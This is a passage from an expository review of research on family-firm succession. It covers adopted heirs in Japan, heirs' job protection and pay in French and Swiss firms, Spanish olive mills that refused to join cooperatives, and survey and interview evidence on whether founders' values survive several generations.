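One of Blind and Lottanti von Mandach's objections concerns how Mehrotra and colleagues selected 425 successions from 915. Mehrotra and colleagues excluded 117 because the firm had already changed leaders within the previous seven years, and they gave no reason for this rule. Chief executives often perform worse after many years in the job, leaving their successors more to fix. If non-blood heirs tended to follow leaders who had stayed too long, they would look better than they were. This concern is reasonable, but Blind and Lottanti von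 Mandach have no data showing that non-blood heirs did follow longer-serving leaders.

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach also argue that marriage mattered more than adoption. Of the 42 non-blood heirs, 40 married a daughter of the family. They checked seven men whom Mehrotra and colleagues name as examples and found that only three had been adopted, none of them before marrying. They add that many Japanese families adopt adults to reduce inheritance tax.

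If families really recruit these heirs through arranged marriage, fewer families can do it. They need a daughter who will accept the match and a talented manager who is single and willing to marry her. A lazy son also no longer risks being replaced by a brother-in-law once his sisters have married other people. These limits weaken the claim that the practice makes sons and managers work harder, but a family with a willing daughter could still use it to find a more capable heir.

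The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A thriving firm can attract a better son-in-law than a struggling one, and the founder's son may prefer a life of leisure if his shares already pay him millions. Consistent with this, firms under non-blood heirs had about 45% more assets than those under blood heirs. But reverse causation would not easily explain why profits improved after the handover. Mehrotra and colleagues also got broadly similar results for profits when they used instrumental variables, including whether the family had a biological son. That check shares a weakness with the Danish method, because having a son may affect how a founder runs the firm.

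The most damaging evidence comes from later years. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach cite a study by Takuji Saito in which heirs' firms did worse than non-family firms between 1990 and 1998, and sons-in-law did worse than sons. They also cite work by Saito and others in which non-blood heirs' firms had higher returns than non-family firms only until 1985. Arranged marriages became much rarer over these decades, so families may have lost a good way of finding talented heirs. If so, the Japanese advantage depended on customs that have since faded, and families elsewhere could not easily copy it.

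Share ownership may also be part of the explanation. Dazai, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance*, note that many Japanese founding families keep supplying top managers without holding enough votes to force the appointments. Among firms run by heirs, they found that those whose managers owned more of the company performed better. An heir with a large personal stake has more to lose from managing badly, whether he was born or married into the family.

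## Whether heirs keep the founder's commitments: evidence from conduct

Heirs can easily say that they share the founder's priorities, so their conduct in a bad year, when keeping a commitment costs money, is better evidence than a mission statement. But the same act can have several motives. An heir who keeps an old pump factory open may be honouring his mother's promise, or he may fear a strike, enjoy his standing in the town or dislike change.

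The best evidence concerns promises to workers, because tax and social security records show who kept a job and what they earned.

### Why a successor might break a promise

Suppose Marta Velde's 130 workers could each earn €40,000 a year elsewhere but accept €38,000 from her because they believe she will keep them on through bad years, though no written contract requires it. Soon after she retires, a slump leaves 30 of them with nothing to do for a year. Keeping them would cost €1.14 million. If her successor dismisses them, the other 100 will stop believing in the promise and demand €40,000, costing the company an extra €200,000 a year.

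Keeping the promise therefore pays off after about six years. A professional CEO who expects to leave after five years and cares only about profits until then would dismiss the 30 workers. An heir who expects to be in charge for 25 years would keep them, even if he cared no more about them than the professional CEO does.

Bach and Serrano-Velarde (2009), in *The Power of Dynastic Commitment*, give this longer horizon as one reason heirs might keep implicit contracts. Their other reason is upbringing. They quote the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, who suggested in 1987 that a family's children "could be raised to believe in the company's paternalism". Either reason would lead heirs to protect jobs, but only the second involves passing on the founder's values.

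### Jobs and pay in heirs' firms

In *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (2007), Sraer and Thesmar studied companies listed on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000. Heirs controlled about a third of them, founders another third, and the rest had widely scattered shareholders. Employment in heir-managed firms changed less when industry sales rose or fell. These firms also paid lower average wages than others and made higher profits, which fits Barontini and Caprio's favourable results for French heirs.

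Some families may prefer lines of business with stable demand, where jobs would be fairly safe under any owner, so the steadier employment need not come from a promise. Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi (2014), in *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms*, found signs of this in data on 7,822 companies in 41 countries from 1988 to 2013. When an industry's sales changed by 10%, the typical non-family firm's sales changed by 5.8% and the typical family firm's by only about 3.7%.

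Ellul and colleagues therefore measured shocks by the change in sales across the firm's industry and by the unexpected part of the change in the firm's own sales. The second measure does not depend on how steady the firm's line of business is. They then estimated how much of each shock firms passed on to their workers.

In countries without public unemployment benefits, a 10% change in industry sales changed employment by 1.4% to 2% at non-family firms, but by only 0.2% to 0.3% at family firms. The difference was even larger for shocks to a firm's own sales, which had no clear effect on employment at family firms in these countries. A preference for stable industries therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

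The families bore much of the cost themselves. When sales dropped, their firms let profits, dividends and cash reserves fall by more than other firms did. They protected jobs less during banking crises, when borrowing was harder.

However, family firms gave workers less protection against pay cuts. Wages followed sales more closely than at other firms, and where the government paid no unemployment benefits, wages were about 6% lower. The wage results are less certain because more than half of the firms did not report wages.

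Ellul and colleagues counted founders and heirs together, so their results do not show whether heirs protect workers as much as founders do. Sraer and Thesmar looked at heirs separately, but they compared different firms, so a founder's commitment could have faded considerably under an heir and still have left workers safer than they would be elsewhere.

### What happens to staff at a handover

Bach and Serrano-Velarde followed French firms through more than 20,000 changes of chief executive between 1997 and 2002. They classed about a fifth as family successions because the new chief executive had the same surname as the old one. Sons-in-law therefore usually counted as outsiders, which probably makes family and outside successions look more alike than they were.

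Bach and Serrano-Velarde looked mainly at managers, comparing the two years before each handover with the two years after. Even before the handover, the share of managers who left each year was about three percentage points lower in firms that would go to a relative. Afterwards the gap was more than five points. After adjusting for firm size, industry and other differences, they estimated that a relative taking over lowered the annual departure rate by 3.4 points and existing managers' annual pay rises by 1.9 points.

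Departures rose after both kinds of handover, so relatives did not keep everything the same. Their firms also hired fewer outside managers and promoted senior managers to executive posts faster.

The study calls these departures layoffs, but it counts every manager who left during the year, including those who resigned or retired. Some may have left an outsider's firm because they disliked the new boss. This definition also helps explain why Pérez-González found no extra job cuts under unrelated successors in America, since an outsider can replace many people and keep the number of jobs the same.

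Families may also avoid appointing a relative when they expect to cut jobs. To address this, Bach and Serrano-Velarde used the firm's name as an instrumental variable, since a relative was about 22 percentage points more likely to take over if the firm shared the departing chief executive's name. The estimated reductions then grew to more than seven points for departures and nearly six for pay increases. These larger figures are doubtful, because the concern for reputation that Scur and Lemos linked to the family name could discourage dismissals whoever is chief executive.

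In the published version, *CEO Identity and Labor Contracts* (2015), Bach and Serrano-Velarde report up to 25% fewer job separations and 20% lower wage growth under CEOs who are relatives. The difference in separations was greater in labour markets where changing jobs was harder, and where a promise of job security is therefore worth most to workers.

*Nepotism and Labor-Market Spillovers Within the Firm* (Jenni, 2026) uses Swiss social security records to study ordinary workers as well as managers. The records contain no job titles, so Jenni assumed that the highest earner in each firm was its chief executive and looked for cases in which a child replaced a father as the highest earner. This method will sometimes identify a succession that never happened, which would make any real effect look smaller.

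Jenni compared 14,497 workers whose firms passed from father to child with the same number whose firms passed to someone else. He matched them by industry, year and sex, and as closely as possible by age, pay, time at the firm and firm size. Three to five years after the handover, workers under a founder's or chief executive's child were 4.7 percentage points more likely to still be at the same firm. The difference was greatest for the lowest-paid workers.

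Their monthly earnings were about 1% lower, a difference Jenni calls only marginally significant. He followed workers even if they changed employers, so this figure includes any pay they lost or gained by moving. Workers in the two groups were equally likely to be employed. On average, staying under an heir did not leave workers better off financially, though some may have valued the greater certainty.

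### A kept promise or a fair exchange

In all of these studies, greater job security comes with lower pay or smaller raises, which suggests that workers give up some pay in return for at least some of that security. Ellul and colleagues' comparison of countries with different unemployment benefits also suggests this. Where benefits replaced half of a worker's previous pay, family firms protected jobs about a third less than where there were no benefits, and the gap between their wages and other firms' wages was also smaller.

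An exchange of job security for lower pay would explain both results, since workers with good state benefits have less reason to accept low pay from a secure employer. An owner who cared about the workers might also worry less about dismissing them if the state would support them, but that concern does not explain why family firms would pay less where benefits are lower.

Other results fit this explanation less well. If Swiss workers were accepting lower pay in exchange for security, those who gained the most security should have lost the most pay. Jenni found that the lowest-paid workers gained the most security, but earnings seemed to fall most in the upper-middle part of the pay scale. His estimates for separate pay groups are too imprecise to show whether workers made this trade. Ellul and colleagues also cite Italian research on the 2008 financial crisis, in which family firms did more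 than other firms to protect workplaces near their headquarters. A family might do that because it cares about its home town, or because it has to live among the people affected.

Even if workers accept lower pay in exchange for job security, an heir still has a promise to keep. They accept the lower pay before they need the protection, so a successor could dismiss them after the firm has saved the money. Long-serving staff have the most to lose. In the French data, average tenure was about 0.2 years longer after family successions than after others, which suggests that long-serving staff were more likely to leave under outsiders.

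Heirs therefore seem to honour promises to workers more often than outside successors do. It is much less clear how much of this conduct comes from sharing the founder's concern for workers, since a long horizon and lower wages could explain most of it.

### Olive mills that refused to join cooperatives

A family may also want to keep control for its own sake. *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (Gómez-Mejía, Haynes and colleagues, 2007) introduced the term socioemotional wealth for the non-financial benefits a family gets from its firm, such as control, identity and the prospect of continuing the dynasty. The paper argued that families take the loss of these benefits seriously and will risk money to avoid it.

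The evidence came from olive oil mills in the Spanish province of Jaén between 1944 and 1998, 1,237 of which were family-owned at some point. Any independent mill could join a cooperative, which faced less business risk and received substantial tax advantages. Spanish law made it hard for a cooperative to turn an applicant away. But a mill that joined could not become independent again, so its family gave up control for good.

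Gómez-Mejía and colleagues found that family mills were more reluctant to give up independence by joining a cooperative than mills owned by unrelated investors, although independence brought a greater risk of failure and of poor results. This choice can make sense for a family that values control, even though it would also lose control if the mill failed. Suppose a mill has a 30% chance of failing within twenty years on its own and a 10% chance inside a cooperative. A family that cares only about income should join. But joining ends the family's control immediately, while staying independent gives it a 70% chance of still controlling the mill after twenty years.

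Families that took this risk were cautious in other ways. Results varied less at family mills than at others, which suggests that families avoided new ventures with uncertain returns. A family can therefore accept a large risk to keep control but refuse smaller ones that might raise profits.

Official registers divided the family mills into three stages. Founders ran 1,086 of them at some point, later relatives owned and managed 241, and relatives owned another 80 but hired professional managers. Some mills passed through more than one stage. Gómez-Mejía and colleagues expected attachment to control to weaken from each stage to the next, and their results supported this, with later generations more willing than founders to give it up.

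Most of this comparison was between different mills. The numbers for the three stages add up to 1,407, only 170 more than the number of family mills, so at most 170 mills can have changed stage during the 54 years. Later owners may also have differed from founders in ways unrelated to their values. For example, six cousins with small stakes are more likely to disagree than a single founder is, and one of them may need cash.

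If attachment to control does weaken, it will weaken least in the dynasties that last, because families that stop caring about control can sell the firm or, in Jaén, could join a cooperative, which ends the dynasty. A family that still controls a firm after three generations is therefore likely to care about control more than most founders' grandchildren do.

### Inferring motives from ownership

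The registers recorded who owned and managed each mill, but not how anyone felt about it. Gómez-Mejía and colleagues inferred socioemotional wealth from family ownership, and critics object that later studies usually do the same. Family owners differ from other owners in several ways besides their feelings. For example, they often have most of their money in one company, which gives them a good financial reason to be careful.

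The olive mill study partly answers this objection. Joining a cooperative was safer, so families who wanted only to protect their money should have been especially keen to join. They were less keen, so something else must have outweighed the financial risk. It could still have been pride, distrust of the cooperative or an inflated idea of their own abilities. A questionnaire could help separate these motives, but families might say what sounds respectable, whereas the mill owners made a choice that put their business at risk.

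Socioemotional wealth is harder to test when it covers many different motives. Davila, Duran and colleagues (2022), in *Socioemotional wealth and family firm performance*, divide it into five parts: family control, identification with the firm, close social ties, emotional attachment and dynastic succession. They found that these do not always work together and may need separate study. They also combined 350 studies and found a small positive relationship between socioemotional wealth and performance, so pursuing it doesn't seem to cost families money on average, despite what happened in the olive mills.

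Most of these five benefits are things a family wants for itself. An heir could keep all of them and still abandon a founder's commitments to other people. Ines could keep control of the pump company, take pride in the Velde name and prepare her daughter to succeed her, while charging the village clinics full price.

### Innovation, the environment and giving

Evidence is thinner on whether heirs keep a founder's commitments to innovation, the environment or charity. Most research in these areas compares family firms with non-family firms, without separating founders from heirs. The results are also mixed. According to Davila and colleagues, some researchers expect families to avoid polluting because it would harm their reputation, while others expect them to avoid the risky investments that cleaner production often needs. Many studies find that family firms spend less on research, but some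 researchers argue that a family must innovate to leave a healthy firm to its children.

The few studies that follow the same firms through a succession allow a more direct comparison. American heirs did not clearly raise research spending, and Norwegian heirs who had worked elsewhere borrowed more than those who had not. Heirs as a group therefore do not seem to become steadily more or less willing to take risks.

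Caution may also start before the heir takes over. In Bach and Serrano-Velarde's French sample, firms that passed to relatives already had less debt than those that passed to outsiders. A researcher who looked only at the years after the handover might wrongly attribute that caution to the heir.

Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are family owners willing to risk "rocking the boat"?* that families' willingness to take risks depends partly on whether they see their circumstances as fixed or changeable. If so, a founder and an heir equally attached to the firm could still make very different decisions about it.

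Charitable giving is hard to track across a succession, because a family can give personally, through a foundation or through its firm. Some generosity, such as Marta's sales to clinics at cost, never appears as a gift.

### When commitments conflict or nobody can enforce them

An heir may be unable to keep all of a founder's priorities at once. Families often keep control by leaving most of their wealth in the firm, which makes them less able to absorb losses. Pagano (2025) cites research finding that owners with less diversified wealth gave employees less protection. Selling some shares might let Jonas protect the workers through a longer slump, but it would weaken the family's control.

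The evidence that heirs keep a founder's commitments is strongest for job security. But workers have some power to hold an heir to that commitment, because they can resign, strike or ask for higher wages, and a long-term owner has to take those costs into account. Attachment to control seems to weaken as ownership spreads among relatives, although the dynasties that last are probably the ones that keep that attachment.

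The village clinics have no such power over Ines. If she raises their prices, they must pay or go without pumps. So evidence that heirs protect workers is a poor guide to how heirs treat people who depend on the founder's goodwill and have nothing to bargain with.

Family firms do not always treat their workers well. *Family businesses and labor relations* (2025), a research review, notes that a family's long horizon can encourage implicit contracts, but conflicts specific to family businesses can damage relations with staff. Davila and colleagues quote a 2020 article by Miller and Le Breton-Miller that warns of unsafe conditions and exploitation in family firms that "have little to fear from public oversight".

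## How closely children's values match their parents': survey evidence

Surveys can reveal more about people's motives than records of their conduct do, because researchers can question a parent and a child separately and compare their answers. Most of these surveys cover ordinary families rather than founders and heirs. They find that children's values are closer to their parents' than to strangers', but usually not by much.

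### Risk and trust in Germany

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2012) used a large German household survey to compare 3,751 children with both their parents. The children were 25 years old on average, and about 40% no longer lived with either parent. Interviewers questioned family members separately, asking them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to say how far they agreed with three statements about trusting others. Answers to the risk question predicted how people gambled for real money in a separate experiment, so the question is a reasonable guide to behaviour.

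If one parent's willingness to take risks was one standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher, holding the other parent's answer fixed. For trust, the figure was 0.24 for mothers and 0.16 for fathers. The two parents' answers together accounted for 7% of the variation in children's willingness to take risks and 12% of the variation in their trust.

Spouses tend to be alike, so a child with a bold mother often has a bold father too. If the other parent's answer is not held fixed, the figure for risk is about 50% larger, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 between one parent and a child. If answers follow a bell curve, a parent who is bolder than average then has a 58% chance of having a child who is too, compared with 50% for an unrelated child.

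The resemblance was fairly specific. A parent's attitude to risk when driving predicted the child's better than the parent's answers about money, sport, careers or health did.

### Patience, generosity and spite in Bangladesh

Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann (2022), in *Economic Preferences across Generations and Family Clusters*, paid people to make choices instead of asking them to describe themselves. They studied 542 families in rural Bangladesh, including 907 children aged 6 to 16. Participants chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, picked one of six gambles, and made four choices about how to divide rewards with an anonymous person from another village. Chowdhury and colleagues classed people as altruistic if they always left the other person with as much as possible, spiteful if they always left as little as possible, egalitarian if they always chose an equal split,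 and selfish if they took the most for themselves.

| Preference | Correlation, mother and child | Correlation, father and child | Correlation, husband and wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Altruistic | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Egalitarian | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Selfish | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spiteful | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

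Of these, altruism best matches Marta Velde's sales of pumps to village clinics at cost, and it has one of the weakest links between parent and child. About 7% of the children were altruistic. The correlation implies that roughly 16% of altruistic mothers' children were altruistic, compared with 6% of other mothers' children. For spite, the equivalent figures are about 65% and 8%.

It isn't clear why spite runs in families so much more strongly. Husbands and wives resembled each other in spitefulness as much as mothers and children did, although relatives arrange most marriages in Bangladesh. Matchmaking or shared surroundings may therefore explain part of the resemblance, in addition to anything parents teach.

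### Political views and basic values

In 1965, researchers questioned more than 1,600 American high school seniors and their parents about politics. They returned in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and by the last survey they could compare the former seniors with their own children. According to ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation*, Clinton Jenkins used these data to show that parents with consistently liberal or conservative views were more likely to pass them on.

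How closely children match their parents also depends on the kind of view. In *Politics Across Generations* (2001), a re-examination of how families pass on political views, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers note that earlier research had found children were most likely to share their parents' views on concrete, emotionally charged subjects that mattered to the parents, and much less likely to share abstract views.

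If the same is true of business, Marta's children may be more likely to learn the rule that village clinics pay cost price than the belief that a company owes something to the poor. But rules go out of date. If the government starts buying pumps for the clinics, an heir who learned only the rule won't know whom Marta would have wanted to help instead.

For broader values, many researchers use a scheme by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It sorts ten basic values into four groups, which form two pairs of opposites:

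- Self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) is the opposite of self-enhancement (power and achievement).
- Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) is the opposite of openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism).

Almost everyone holds all ten values to some extent, so people differ mainly in which they put first. Marta's promise to the clinics belongs under self-transcendence, while a wish to keep things as her own parents left them would belong under conservation.

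*Accounting for parent-child value congruence*, a review chapter, describes parents' success in influencing their children's values as "quite limited". In *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, Knafo and Schwartz questioned 547 adolescents and their parents. Adolescents who identified more with their parents were more willing to accept the values they thought their parents wanted them to have. A loyal heir can therefore still fail to share the founder's values if he has misunderstood them.

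Religious values may pass on more reliably. Luria's *Parent–child transmission of religious and secular values in Israel* studied 211 Jewish families with adult children. Parents and children largely agreed on religious values when both parents were religious, and in some families with only one religious parent.

Parents and children have similar values partly because they share a culture. *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* compares 212 pairs of mothers and adolescents in northern Italy with 222 in Israel. Values were more uniform in the Italian sample, so even an unrelated mother and teenager would have had similar values, which strongly inflated the apparent similarity within Italian families. If Jonas shares Marta's values only because most people in their country do, a professional CEO from the same country would probably share them too.

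### Genes or upbringing

*The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes* (Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt, 2024) repeated the German study with twins aged about 17 and 23. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If siblings were alike because of their upbringing, fraternal twins should resemble each other about as much as identical twins do.

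Spörlein and colleagues attribute about 33% of the variation in willingness to take risks, and 43% to 49% of the variation in trust, to genes. The home environment that twins share explained none of the variation in risk-taking and at most about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest came from experiences that siblings don't share and from measurement error. The links between parents and children were weaker than in the original study. For risk-taking, they were about half to two-thirds smaller for mothers and three-quarters smaller for fathers.

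A child gets half of each parent's genes, so genes that explain 33% of the variation would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.17 between parent and child, which is most of the 0.24 in the original study. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents who make more effort are more likely to pass on a trait, but that effort seems to achieve little for general attitudes to risk and trust.

These results probably apply less to a founder's commitments. Jonas may inherit a cautious temperament through his genes, but someone has to tell him about a promise to village clinics. Twin studies also overstate the role of genes if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

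### What happens after several handovers

If earlier generations influence a child's values only through the child's parents, the correlations multiply from one generation to the next. A parent-child correlation of 0.5 then gives a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 between Marta and her great-grandchild, who takes over at the third handover. A parent-child correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.03.

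| Correlation between parent and child | Chance that an above-average founder's child is above average | Correlation with the founder after three handovers | Chance that the third heir is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 58% | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.03 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.125 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.34 | 61% |

On this assumption, the third heir's values are only slightly closer to the founder's than a random person's would be, unless children resemble their parents far more than most surveys suggest. But several things can slow this decline in resemblance.

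Dohmen and colleagues found that even newly married couples had similar attitudes, with a correlation of 0.34 for trust. A trusting mother therefore tends to have a trusting husband, who also influences the child. Including his influence raises the correlation between mother and child from 0.24 to about 0.29 (0.24 + 0.34 × 0.16). After three handovers, the correlation would be about 0.03 instead of 0.01.

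Suppose the correlation between parent and child on some value is 0.5, but a fifth of the variation in that value comes from a religion that every generation of the family keeps. Religion's influence does not fade, so the correlation between the founder and the heir after three handovers is about 0.24, rather than the 0.125 it would be if it halved with each generation. An unrelated successor of the same religion would share that influence too.

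Marta may spend years with her grandchildren and could influence them directly. If a grandparent one standard deviation above average directly raises a grandchild's score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the correlation between parent and child stays at 0.5, the correlation between founder and heir after three handovers would be about 0.20.

Choosing a like-minded child could matter most. Suppose Marta is two standard deviations above average in generosity, and the family always appoints the most generous of three children. With a parent-child correlation of 0.5, the third heir would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.25 if the family ignored generosity. Even with a correlation of 0.24, the third heir would average about 1.1. As in the earlier example about ability, these figures are slightly too high.

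Most of that improvement comes from careful selection rather than family ties, since the most generous of ten random strangers would also average about 1.5. A family knows its candidates better, but a child who wants the company has as much reason as a stranger to pretend to be generous. Each heir must also choose by Marta's standard. If Jonas is less generous than his mother and picks the child most like himself, careful selection will preserve his values instead of hers.

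Measurement error makes the similarity between generations seem to decline faster than it does. People answer the same question differently on different days, which makes parents and children look less alike than they are. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.6, a measured correlation of 0.24 between parent and child would correspond to a true correlation of 0.24 ÷ 0.6 = 0.40. The correlation after three handovers would then be 0.06 instead of 0.01. This error is probably substantial. When Dohmen and colleagues estimated one spouse's attitudes from the answers of that spouse's parents, the estimated similarity between husbands and wives almost doubled.

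### Differing from the founder without being worse

A falling correlation means that the founder's values predict the heir's less and less well, not that heirs become worse people. Because of regression to the mean, an unusually callous founder's children are, on average, kinder than the founder. In Bangladesh, about a third of the children of spiteful mothers were not spiteful.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that values stay the same, either. If every heir gave away exactly half as much as their parent, the correlation between parents and children would be perfect, because the most generous parents would still have the most generous children. But after three handovers, each family would give an eighth of what its founder gave. Correlations measure whether people keep their place within their generation, so they don't reflect changes that affect a whole generation.

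### What surveys of business owners add

Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the Roots*, emailed 30,000 German companies and got usable answers from 1,003 people who managed a firm their family owned. Respondents read 40 short descriptions of people's priorities and rated how similar each person was to themselves. The researchers converted these ratings into a score from 1 to 6 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Self-direction scored highest, at 5.12, followed by benevolence at 4.78. Power scored 3.60 and tradition 3.31, although people often think of family firms as traditional. Some respondents may have given the answers they thought sounded best.

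The owners ranged from founders to members of the sixth generation or later. Their generation had almost no relation to their values:

| Group of values | Correlation with the owner's generation |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | −0.02 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.04 |
| Openness to change | −0.03 |
| Conservation | 0.07 |

These figures compare founders and heirs from different firms, so they don't show whether heirs keep their own founders' values. If a generous founder had a selfish heir and a selfish founder had a generous heir, the founders and heirs would be equally generous on average, even though neither heir resembled their own founder.

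Ruf and colleagues also asked the owners about socioemotional wealth. Owners who put more weight on the welfare of others reported closer ties with employees, suppliers and the community (coefficient 0.33, adjusted for their other values, firm size and other characteristics). The wish to pass the firm on to the next generation was associated with conservation values (coefficient 0.20). In a follow-up analysis, this wish was also weakly linked to self-enhancement, but its link to concern for others was too uncertain to establish. A founder who strongly wants to keep the firm in the family therefore does not necessarily care about its workers.

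Ruf and colleagues say these results show how values influence a firm's behaviour, but they didn't observe behaviour. The same person rated both the values and the firm, so an owner who likes to appear caring could have rated both highly. The French and Swiss employment records are better evidence of what heirs do, though they don't show what heirs believe.

None of these surveys questioned both a founder and the heir who took over the same firm. To measure value drift directly, researchers would have to question a founder and all of the founder's children before the founder retired, then question the successor again after ten years in charge. They would need answers from the children who were passed over to tell whether the founder had chosen the child with the most similar values. Interviews with business families sometimes include two generations of the same firm, but they cover far fewer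 people.

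## How values change in business families: interviews and company histories

Interviews and company histories can follow a single value through one family and record why people kept or dropped it. They cover too few families to measure how often either happens.

### Eight Austrian families

For *From transmission to co-creation* (2025), Luft, Heider and colleagues interviewed 23 members of eight Austrian business families, aged 18 to 83. The researchers asked them what they were proud of, how family conflicts unfolded and how relatives talked to one another. They sorted the answers using Schwartz's list of values, and noted who influenced whom and whether this happened at home or in the firm.

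*From 'Passing Down' to 'Building Up'* (2025) summarizes research on how values pass between generations in business families. The researchers expected a mostly stable handover, because a family's business reflects the older generation's values. They found some continuity, but in some families power gave way to autonomy, achievement to sustainability, or conformity to stimulation. The last two changes are large because they cross between groups of values that Schwartz treats as opposites.

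Luft and colleagues describe four processes through which the generations reworked their values:

- **Recognition:** each generation accepts the other's values as legitimate, even when it does not share them.
- **Negotiation:** relatives argue about what a value requires, usually over a real business decision.
- **Adoption:** one generation takes up a value from the other. Parents can learn from children this way too.
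- **Reinterpretation:** the family keeps the original aim but applies it to new circumstances.

At Marta Velde's pump company, Jonas might argue that her promise to sell to clinics at cost should now include free repairs. If Marta agreed, they would have negotiated and reinterpreted the promise without abandoning it.

One heir told the interviewers, "My father never shared the financials with me", and for that reason made transparency a key principle after taking over. The father clearly influenced this heir, but as an example to avoid. A survey that measured only how alike they were could not distinguish this heir from one who had never noticed how the father ran the firm. The case also complicates the idea that heirs who join the firm early absorb their parents' beliefs, because seeing a parent's methods up close can give an heir reason to reject them.

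But the explanation is the heir's own, and people often find neat reasons for their principles afterwards. An unrelated successor of the same age might also have opened the accounts. The study covers only business families, so it has no such successors to compare with the heirs.

In *Multigenerational family firms*, Tarek el Sehity, one of the researchers, also reports that values often stayed close to the founding generation's at first, and that the main change typically came between the second and third generations. If resemblance halved at each handover, the largest drop would come at the first. Perhaps founders who are still alive restrain their children more than their grandchildren. But the pattern may be an accident of the sample. The eight families had between two and six generations of leadership, so at least one had no third generation of leaders to compare.

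### An heir who rejected the family trade

The clearest reversal in these interviews involved the heir to a meat processing plant. El Sehity reports in *Family values* that the heir rejected the slaughter of animals on ethical grounds, which led the firm to launch a range of plant-based products. El Sehity writes that the change transformed the business "while sustaining its entrepreneurial vision".

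This heir carried on the founder's work if we say the founder wanted to build an inventive food company, but turned against it if we say he wanted to supply people with good meat and saw nothing wrong with that. El Sehity gives the heir's reasons but not the older generation's view.

In another family, members of the third generation abandoned the founder's secretive, controlling management style and made open feedback part of the company's culture. Employees may well have preferred the new values.

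Luft and colleagues compare a family's values to a plant whose flowers differ but share the same roots. In their example, a grandfather cared about power, his daughter came to value autonomy after living under his authority, and her children kept that value because it was useful to them. They see this as healthy renewal, which it may be, and it probably helps relatives who disagree keep working together. But it does little to reassure someone who trusted the grandfather because of what he would do with the company.

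Almost any change can pass as reinterpretation if the original value is vague enough. Ines could charge the village clinics full price and say she was honouring her mother's concern for them because the profits would pay for better pumps, even though the clinics would still have to find the money. A stricter test would be to ask Marta, before she retired, which decisions would break her promise, and then compare her answer with what Ines did.

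### Seven South African families

Kupangwa, Farrington and Venter (2023), in *Transgenerational value transmission in business-owning families*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about seven Black business-owning families in South Africa. Their firms ranged from a marketing agency with 10 employees to a petroleum and gas company with 338. The researchers interviewed 12 relatives and five long-serving employees, and identified four conditions that seemed to help parents pass on their values:

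- strict parenting, with little room for children to negotiate
- a loving family whose members talked openly
- encouragement from an early age to think independently and take responsibility
- parents who consistently lived by their own values, including African traditions

Several of the adults Kupangwa and colleagues interviewed were grateful for their strict upbringing, and some were raising their own children the same way. Earlier research had suggested that strict parenting creates emotional distance and makes children less receptive, but Kupangwa and colleagues suggest that it works differently in cultures that put the group before the individual. However, 10 of the 12 relatives worked in the family firm, so children who resented their upbringing enough to leave would have been less likely to appear in the study.

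The founder of the marketing agency said that she had never known her own mother and had struggled to form a close relationship with her daughter, who agreed that they had not bonded. The founder also said that hard work was a value that had not carried over to her daughter. This fits the researchers' account of the role of warmth, but a single strained relationship cannot show that the lack of warmth was the cause.

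Most interviewees thought the generations in their family had similar values. Kupangwa and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on these impressions and did not compare each generation's values directly. In three of the seven families, they interviewed relatives from only one generation, who also had to speak for the others.

Such impressions probably overstate the similarity. A parent may want to believe a child has turned out well, and the child may not want to contradict the parent in front of a stranger, especially in a family that teaches respect for elders. Broad words can also hide disagreement. Marta and Jonas might both say they believe in "respecting people", although Marta means charging poor clinics less and Jonas means being polite to the staff.

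According to the interviews, younger relatives valued independence more than their elders did and brought new methods into the firms.

A second paper on the same seven families, *Institutional carriers of values* (Kupangwa, Venter and Farrington, 2025), describes how leaders try to spread their values through the company. They set an example, talk about their values at meetings and lunches, display symbols, reward the behaviour they want, and write codes of conduct. The founder of a logistics company kept a toy aeroplane and a toy ship in the office to show what he wanted the firm to own, even after he was gone. He also gave employees shares through a trust.

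These methods would not bind an heir equally, because it is easy to throw out a toy aeroplane or rewrite a code of conduct but much harder to take shares back from employees. The paper describes what leaders hoped to achieve more than what they did achieve. Four of the five employees interviewed were managers, and all had stayed for at least five years, so they were probably more comfortable with the family's values than most of their colleagues.

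### Cadbury and the idea of inviolable values

If a founder's values became part of the company, they might not depend on the heirs. In *Sacralization and the Intergenerational Transmission of Values in Cadbury*, Suddaby, Ng and colleagues (2023) argue that this happened at the British chocolate maker Cadbury. The business grew out of a shop John Cadbury opened in 1824. The Cadburys were Quakers, members of a Protestant movement known for plain living, opposition to war and honest dealing.

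The Cadbury family sold nearly all its shares when the company went public in 1969, but two brothers from the fourth generation, Adrian and Dominic, held senior posts until Dominic retired as chairman in 2000. The American food company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010.

Suddaby and colleagues use "sacralization" to mean making values so central to a company that its managers treat them as inviolable. They divide the process into three parts. The family first translated its religious values into secular principles that others could accept, such as fairness and equality. Managers then had to judge whether a decision was morally right as well as profitable. Finally, managers had to put the interests of the whole company and of society above those of any person or group. In a 2024 summary of the research, *When the Family Leaves the Business, Can Their Values Remain?*, they say that many of the founders'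 descendants stopped being Quakers, but these values survived and continued to guide decisions under Kraft.

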